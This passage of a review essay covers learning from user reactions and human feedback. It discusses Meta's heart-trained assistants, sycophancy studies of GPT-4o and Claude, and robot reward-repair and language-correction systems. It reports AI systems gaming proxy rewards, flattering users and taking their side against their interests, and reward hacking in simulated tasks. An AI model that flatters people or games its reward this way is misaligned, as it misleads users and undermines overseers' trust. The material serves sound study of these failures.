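|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
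| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version increased hearts by 28%, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%, so Han and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the increase as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety. The moderate version's helpfulness score fell by only 4 to 5%, which a company might reasonably accept, but its gain in hearts is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Hearts are so rare that even the 28% increase amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

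The goodbyes appeared because users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so the reward model scored farewells highly. In one example, a user said hello, and the assistant replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

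Farewells probably account for only a small part of the extra hearts. If a message with "bye" earns twice the usual number, raising the share of such messages by 2 percentage points adds about 2% to the total, compared with the observed 28%. More of the increase probably came from a change of tone, since the answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Slightly warmer and less critical answers about people's marriages would be harder for a company to notice than extra goodbyes, which are easy to count.

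The reward model also had weaknesses that a warmer tone could hide. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the assistant for correctly refusing a harmful request, because people seldom react to a refusal with a heart. Removing such cases from the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### Why another Meta team kept reactions in a minor role

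*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

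The version that failed, version 12, left the regularity of use almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reduced the amount of use by 2.9%. Yet on prompts from users, the team's reward model had scored its answers above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, while successful versions typically had win rates between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards behaviour that the reward model could not score reliably, much as in the endless Pong rallies. They now try to keep the win rate below 65%.

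The main reward in this project came from annotators' comparisons, so version 12 says little about whether users' reactions are better or worse than paid judgements. The team's more specific objection to reactions is that they reflect several things besides the quality of an answer:

| What users do | What a reward model can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer | To prefer long answers to clarifying questions |
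| Give a thumbs-up as the conversation ends | To prefer thanks, good wishes and flattery |
| Give very different proportions of positive reactions in different uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests | To recognise the kind of conversation instead of judging the answer |
| React to how the whole conversation has gone | To score the user's earlier mood instead of the latest answer |

Nie and colleagues therefore use predicted reactions to help select training examples, rather than using reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the software ranks them mainly by the annotator-based reward, with the predicted reactions as additional scores. The best answers become training examples. A spurious feature can still affect the ranking, but only among answers the model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can keep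 changing the model in whatever direction raises the score.

Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, found some support for this distinction. They work on Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, and trained models to bring about a mixture of desirable user behaviours. With reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 116 to 253 words, and the extra text added little. Training on a fixed set of the model's own better and worse answers produced a similar gain in predicted retention with about a seventeenth of the computing. However, one of the methods they tried for learning from the fixed set produced a model whose answers collapsed into a repeated filler word.

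Chat assistants can pick up bad habits from sources other than the reward. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that their reward model scored, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model copied the style of the earlier messages in each conversation. Fixing the reward therefore might not stop an assistant from becoming more flattering.

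### Approval now and interests later

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, suggest that people do not always see through a flattering assistant and that it can harm them. They tested 11 language models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where readers had judged that the poster did. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

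The Decoder describes an example from the study in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top Reddit reply said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that they used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the April 2025 update strengthened a tendency that already existed.

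Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured what flattery does. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that did one or the other:

| Effect of approving replies, compared with disapproving ones | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
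|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −28% and −21% | −10% |

After disapproving replies, 75% of participants' letters to the other person contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after approving replies. Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15% better. In the live chats, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the assistant again for similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence.

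The study compares an approving assistant with a disapproving one but includes no neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The lack of a neutral assistant limits what the live chats can show, because nobody had established who was at fault in those conflicts, and some of the people who became more apologetic may have had little to apologise for. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem and showed larger effects. The evidence for the "dependence" in the title is what people said about using the assistant again, which is weaker than a record of what they did.

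In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs had an above-average share of thumbs-up. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then said things like "it wasn't me" and soon regretted sending it.

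A thumbs-up for the draft message would have entered the training data before the user's regret, which might never have been recorded. Immediate ratings caused the same problem for the shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues built, but a customer can at least check whether a television has the advertised feature. Someone whose assistant wrongly assures them that they were right in a quarrel may never learn otherwise. In the few cases where Sharma and colleagues could see that users had acted on false beliefs the assistant had confirmed, most of those users expressed no regret.

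Sharma and colleagues' evidence is observational, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. They also acknowledge the more innocent possibility that people sometimes simply want to hand over a decision. A reward based only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cannot distinguish someone who sensibly delegated a decision from someone who will regret delegating it.

### The case for users' reactions

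Companies still have good reasons to collect users' reactions. OpenAI finds them useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A user also knows things that an annotator can only guess, such as whether an answer dealt with the question the user had in mind.

Annotators' judgments are also an imperfect standard. Nie and colleagues asked three annotators which of two answers was more engaging. Their reward models predicted a randomly chosen annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy was about 71%. Much of the disagreement presumably reflects taste, which is a reason to collect feedback from the people who will use the product.

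Han and colleagues also found that hearts predict whether people keep using the assistant. They compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying active were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same difference in thumbs-down. The reward model also predicted reactions well. Across ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not trained on hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received from users.

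However, the link between giving hearts and staying is a correlation. People who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and come back more often, in which case training the assistant to earn hearts would not persuade anyone else to stay. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the assistant on their first day, but that only partly solves the problem.

Retention is itself a proxy, and this more basic problem would remain even if an effect on retention were proven. People return to an assistant that solves their problems, but they may also return to one that always takes their side, as Cheng and colleagues' participants said they would. In the formula, retention is another $r$ with an unknown $\alpha$.

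Zhu and colleagues give the clearest evidence of this. Using simulated users, they chose among possible answers according to various predicted behaviours. Choosing only answers that the user was likely to agree with improved predicted retention about 95% as much as using their full mixture of 26 signals. But when the researchers rewarded agreement and similar signals, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. The researchers attribute the fewer signs of distress to people revealing less about themselves, not to their feeling better. A company that looked only at retention would have considered the agreement-only version nearly as good as the best one.

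Slingshot AI's solution was to reward agreement and appreciation alongside signs of progress, such as the user gaining an insight, and to penalise complaints and disengagement. In a live test, the resulting model increased retention and several of these behaviours. The company did not measure whether users' symptoms improved, because too few people complete the questionnaires. It argues that people have to return to benefit, and that earlier work on Ash linked heavier use with greater improvement. This argument is reasonable up to a point, but the company also needs people to return.

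### What the companies changed

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help when users later come to resent the flattery, but not when they never recognise it.

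In April 2025, OpenAI let users' approval outweigh its testers' unease. Under its new launch rule, OpenAI says, such unease alone can stop a release. Training now also depends less on human reactions. Sharma and colleagues report that developers often add artificial training examples generated from a written specification or "constitution" for the model's behaviour, although human feedback still plays a central part. Developers can use these documents to state explicitly that the model should not flatter people, which they cannot do through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

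### Who is specifying the behaviour

When an assistant learns from hearts, users and the company both define the reward. Users decide which messages get a heart, but Meta decided that hearts would count, and chose them over thumbs after looking at retention. Han and colleagues leave out the company's part when they write that users, not researchers, define the reward. People often give hearts when a conversation is ending, so training on hearts rewards goodbyes. Nie and colleagues instead used whether the user writes again within ten minutes, which rewards keeping the conversation going. The same users having the same conversations could thus produce an assistant that ends conversations too soon or one that prolongs them too much, depending on which signal the company picks.

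The company also chooses how much weight to give users' reactions in training. Meta's aggressive version gave them more weight than its moderate version did, and it said goodbye noticeably more often and was less helpful, even though users had done nothing differently.

Finally, the company pools everyone's reactions, and some users contribute far more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companionship chats make up 10% of messages and receive hearts 0.55% of the time, while all other messages receive them 0.05% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.1%, as at Meta, but 55% of the hearts come from a tenth of the messages. People who use the assistant for companionship would largely set its tone for people who use it for spreadsheets. By contrast, the robot trainers who gave too much praise affected only their own robot and could see what it did next.

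OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem when it wrote that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It promised to let users choose between personalities and influence their conversations through real-time feedback. Users could already give written instructions, which let someone who dislikes flattery change how their own assistant behaves, whereas their thumbs-down is one of millions of ratings that help shape the assistant for everyone.

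## Robots that combine written rewards, plain language and users' answers

Some recent robot systems combine methods, much as chat assistants let users both write instructions and rate answers. Systems from 2025 and 2026 start with a rough reward function or a few demonstrations and use people's answers to correct these, or use a language model to turn a description into code. Programming skill matters much less with these systems, but users have more to check because a single answer or sentence can change what the robot does in situations they have never seen.

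### Repairing a rough reward

An owner who writes "1 point per dish in the sink" has described most of the table-clearing task correctly. The reward goes wrong mainly where the robot finds a shortcut, such as throwing the plates. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to it:

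$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = r_{\text{written}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the state that follows. The correction $g$ is a neural network, and the method starts with no correction at all. It then repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record complete runs of that policy and of a *reference policy*, which might imitate a few human demonstrations and need not be good.
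3. Ask a person which run is better, in pairs with one run from each policy.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far.

As with online feedback in Pong, any new shortcut turns up in the next set of comparisons.

An invented example shows why the correction must be fitted carefully. Suppose the written reward is one point per dish in the sink. The throwing robot gets 10 dishes in, a slow, careful reference policy gets 6 in, and the owner prefers the careful run. Under the usual preference formula, the written reward gives that choice a probability of only 2%. To raise it to 90%, the correction has to shift the difference between the two totals by 6.2 points. If it adds 6.2 points to the careful run, some of those points might reward the reference policy's bad habits, such as long pauses between dishes. If it subtracts 6.2 points from the throwing run instead, a quick, careful robot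 that clears 9 dishes still gets 9 points.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build this choice into the loss that training reduces:

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\right]$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the standard loss for fitting comparisons, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run $\tau$. The middle term penalizes any correction to pairs that the written reward already ranks as the person does. For pairs where the written reward and the person disagree, the last term penalizes changes to the run the person preferred, so most of the correction goes to the other run. Both terms are based on the assumption that the written reward is usually too generous when it is wrong. Because this assumption may not hold, their weights $\lambda_1$ and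 $\lambda_2$ shrink over the rounds, so the comparisons gradually come to determine the correction.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks with rewards known to go wrong:

| Task | Written reward | What a system trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| Set lockdown rules in a pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected |
| Give insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts a low cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
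| Control self-driving cars near a motorway entrance | Average speed of all vehicles | Blocks the slip road so that nobody can join |
| Water tomatoes in a small grid | Counts tomatoes that look watered | Visits a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered |

For comparison, they also learned a reward from scratch with Christiano and colleagues' method, starting it off with runs from the reference policy. After two rounds of comparisons, the repaired reward produced much better behaviour than any alternative in three of the tasks. In the traffic task, it did about as well as learning from scratch. Some alternatives caught up after many more comparisons, but their performance often fluctuated or got worse as answers accumulated. Knowing when to stop would require measuring the true reward, which nobody can do when the task has no defined reward.

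When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the extra terms from the loss, the correction started rewarding the reference policy's poor actions, and performance became lower and less stable. The choice of reference policy mattered less, since the method matched or beat the alternatives even with a random one. In the insulin task, however, a policy that trained on the repaired reward for much longer than usual eventually got worse.

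In these experiments, a program made the comparisons instead of people, because asking experts for so many judgements would have cost too much. It used the true reward, with some random error. The method would probably do worse with human judges. A run of the insulin task has 5,760 steps, and few people could say which of two such runs was better overall. In the tomato task, the program's comparisons were based on which plants were actually wet, while a person judging by appearance would make the same mistake as the written reward.

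Somebody also has to write the rough reward. A manufacturer could write one that covers what most owners want, such as not breaking plates, and leave each owner to correct the rest. This would suit household robots better than asking every owner to start from nothing, but it is untested.

### Asking about one feature

A comparison between two complete runs doesn't show which of their many differences determined the user's preference. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot identify what it is unsure about and tell the user.

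Their robot learns from demonstrations, in which a person guides its arm by hand. Its reward is a weighted sum of *features*, measurable aspects of the task such as the distance to a laptop or the tilt of a coffee mug. If the mug stays upright in every demonstration but passes the laptop at all sorts of distances, either the person doesn't mind about the laptop or they were too busy with the mug to think about it. The researchers give the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ as

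$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of feature $i$, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how carefully they attended to it. The data depend only on the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$. When attention is zero, any value of $\theta_i$ fits equally well, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help.

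The software therefore uses simulated demonstrations to help find features that vary more than they would if someone were attending to them. A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

Twelve people with moderate experience of robots tried this on a real arm that carried a mug across a table. The researchers told them all four aims: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two doubtful features under every form of request:

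| Request | What the robot did first | Change in reward score (on a scale of 0 to 1) | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Nothing | −0.018 | 2 |
| Rollout | Showed how it would do the task | −0.016 | 5 |
| Explanation | Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 | 5 |

Only the request that named the feature improved the learned reward, and the gain was small. People who only watched the robot's attempt often misidentified the feature it had wrong. So even people who know all the aims of a task can struggle to tell from a robot's behaviour which one it has misunderstood.

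Most of the gain seems to come from how the software used the demonstrations. After an explanation, it gave the named feature a high $\beta$ in the new demonstrations and the other features a low one. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations changed the score by −0.017, about as much as the unguided ones did. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But the weighting is justified only if the software has told the person what to attend to, so a question is useful here partly because it determines how the software should interpret the answer.

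Naming a feature also made people less careful about the others, which helps explain why the weighting mattered. When the robot asked about its distance from the person, the distance from the laptop in participants' demonstrations varied 3.4 times as much as in the unguided condition, and the tilt of the mug varied 1.9 times as much. When it asked about the laptop, the tilt varied 2.1 times as much. Participants were partly following instructions, since the researchers had asked them to focus on what the robot didn't understand. But a system that learned from these demonstrations without accounting for this would underestimate how much spilling coffee matters.

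The named feature also varied more. Some people understood "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. On average, participants kept almost the same distance as without guidance.

### Better questions

Demonstrating again is hard for someone who struggled the first time. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, discards what it inferred about the doubtful ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have a weight near zero. It then asks which of two movements the person prefers, choosing the pair that should reduce its uncertainty most. In simulation, this corrected starting point improved the reward score by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3%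 after ten, relative to a standard method that chose its questions the same way but treated the original demonstrations as reliable throughout.

Twelve other people then answered ten comparisons for each of two doubtful features in four conditions. The researchers varied whether the robot used the corrected starting point and whether it named the feature in question. Each change improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and the two together worked best. Naming the feature also lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. As expected, physical effort was far lower than in the earlier study (4 points compared with 32), since participants clicked on videos instead of moving a robot arm.

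The study gives only limited support for the complete system. Participants watched simulated movements, a program produced the initial demonstrations, and the researchers supplied the correct list of doubtful features. They also told participants what to want, as in the arm study.

Focusing on one feature causes a different problem with comparisons. If people attend only to the laptop, their answers show how the robot should treat the laptop but say nothing about how much spilling matters by comparison. In simulations with one doubtful feature, the reward score rose over the first few explained questions and then fell. The cause is a rule that limits the overall size of the weights:

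$$\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 + \dots \leq 1$$

Suppose the robot begins with a weight of 0.8 on keeping the mug upright, and answers about the laptop raise the weight on the laptop feature to 0.9. The weight on keeping the mug upright can then be at most 0.44, although nobody has said that spilling matters less. One participant was unsure how much to favour the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the question as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested how people would respond to instructions that change halfway through.

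The robot can also change the scene it asks about, which helps when the available behaviour offers nothing useful to compare, as often happened in Minecraft. If a delivery robot's possible routes all cross grass, comparing them can't show whether its owner would prefer gravel. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the software creates a map where the routes differ. It draws several guesses about the owner's preferences, plans the best route under each, and searches for the map and pair of routes that would best tell the guesses apart.

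Twenty-five people answered six such questions in each of two tasks. On the delivery task, the learned reward had a median correlation of 0.78 with the intended one, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other ways of choosing questions. On a tabletop task, the medians were 0.97, 0.75 and 0.51, but the difference between the best two was not significant. Here too, the researchers decided which surfaces and objects the robot should avoid.

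All these systems can ask only about features that somebody has already defined, and those definitions can themselves be proxies. In a kitchen test, Merker and colleagues' software measured distance to a stove from the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could score well while passing close to the stove's edge. An owner who answered questions about "distance to the stove" would have no reason to suspect this.

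### Programs from a description

Language models give non-programmers a more direct way to specify tasks. Earlier systems used them to choose a robot's actions or write its programs, and one system, Eureka, used a language model to write reward functions as code. The newer systems add checks on what the model writes and let users correct it over several turns.

In *SkillComposer*, Woods and Seifi (2026) describe a system for programming a simulated care robot in ordinary language. One language model writes a program from five basic commands, such as grasping an object or moving to a position. A second model compares the program with the user's request and sends back criticism if they don't match. The models go through up to five rounds before the robot moves. The system also saves sequences of commands that recur in accepted programs, such as the steps for handing someone an object, and offers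 them to the first model as new commands.

The criticism made the largest difference. On requests such as feeding someone a peach and then a banana, the first model succeeded 2% of the time on its own and 98% of the time with the critic. Adding the saved sequences raised this to 100% and roughly halved the length of the programs. But on requests that involved spatial relations, such as moving the rightmost banana to the left of a can, adding them lowered success from 76% with the critic alone to 40%.

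Twelve people aged 23 to 67, with little or no experience of programming or robotics, then used the full system and a plain version with only the first model:

| Task | Success, plain version | Success, SkillComposer | Messages, plain version | Messages, SkillComposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange objects | 50% | 92% | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Prepare a meal | 92% | 92% | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Feed the person | 75% | 67% | 6.6 | 3.5 |

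With the plain version, people had to learn to break a request into single steps, which is a mild form of programming. Most learned this quickly, so the gap closed after the first task. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred SkillComposer.

Feeding was the exception, although the difference of 8 percentage points is only one person. Feeding often needed small adjustments near the end, when a quick response helped more than a well-planned program. An adjustment such as "a little to the left" is easier to choose while watching the spoon than to describe in advance, so immediate feedback such as TAMER's still seems useful here.

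These results weaken the claim that relying on end users to program robots is destined to fail. People who could not program obtained working programs, usually with a few sentences. But these programs were lists of actions, with no standard for choosing between, say, a faster meal and a cleaner one. Woods and Seifi also designed the critic to compare the program with the request, so it can't detect a wish that the user left out.

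### Corrections that change what the robot considers

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses language for a narrower purpose. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system in which a typed correction changes the list of features in the robot's reward. Suppose that a robot carries coffee over a laptop and the user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model makes up to three changes:

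- It adds distance to the laptop as a feature and writes the code that measures it.
- It generalises the feature to other electronic devices, such as phones.
- It removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

Demonstrations then set the weights. The argument for dividing the work this way is that words are good at conveying what matters, and demonstrations show how to balance it against everything else.

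Unlike the people who trained the robots with buttons, a FLEX user can add a feature that no designer thought of, but the code still has to calculate it from information the robot has.

In simulated tests where the robot needed to generalise a feature, FLEX scored 0.91 out of 1, while a method that could only add features scored 0.59. A language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored erratically, from 0.64 to 0.99 across seven kinds of error. The researchers used GPT-4o, so a current model might not need to go through the changes one at a time.

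Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed five corrections in a row for each of three methods. They rated FLEX higher than the add-only method on performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unwanted side effects. When the researchers combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

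The screen helped the participants considerably by showing the goal path beside the robot's current one. They had to describe a visible difference, which is easier than noticing that something is wrong or deciding what they would prefer. The experts' demonstrations also determined the weights.

FLEX currently ignores what users' corrections imply about weights. A user who types "stay even further away from the laptop" is asking for a larger weight, but the system only registers that the laptop matters, which it had already recorded. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which its developers acknowledge fails for personal or unusual preferences. For example, most people would want coffee kept away from all electronics, so the robot might refuse to put a cup on a broken tablet that its owner uses as a tray.

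### Telling whether the robot has improved

In TAMER, the trainer presses a button to rate the last few seconds of behavior, which they have just watched. In FLEX, however, a correction about a laptop can change how the robot behaves around a phone in another room, so the user has to judge a whole policy that applies mostly to situations they haven't seen.

*Assessing Policy Updates* tested how well people do this. 280 people trained an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. They knew how many points each thing was worth. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and marked the actions they would have chosen differently. The software then picked, from a small set of ready-made policies, the one that best matched their corrections. Three of the four groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The fourth group got the new policy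 automatically, without a comparison.

In the group without a choice, the new policy was better on average across 18 test grids only 65% of the time, even though people had given sensible corrections. The researchers had warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse, but how well the other groups noticed a harmful update depended on the scene they saw. People who saw both policies on the grid where they had given the corrections recognised a harmful update only 42.0% of the time, worse than guessing. People who saw a grid chosen to bring out the difference recognised one 72.7% of the time.

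At these rates, if 35 out of 100 updates don't help, people who look only at the original scene would keep about 20 of those 35, and people who see the revealing scene would keep about 10. The final agents scored 9.77 on average in the group that saw revealing scenes and 8.11 in the group that had no choice.

The original scene is misleading because the software selected the new policy to fit the corrections made there. An owner who complains about the laptop and then sees the robot avoid it will probably be satisfied, even if the robot now brushes past the wine glasses. Participants also felt that the original scene showed most clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. Satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy, as it was for the people who preferred writing goals to rewards.

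The better method can't be used directly on a household robot, because the researchers found the revealing grid by calculating where the two policies' true scores differed most. That calculation requires a reward function, which an undefined task lacks. A robot could instead look for scenes where the old and new policies act most differently, much as CRED looks for maps that separate its guesses. Some differences, such as going round the table clockwise instead of anticlockwise, would not matter to the owner, and the robot would need further answers from the owner to learn which ones do.
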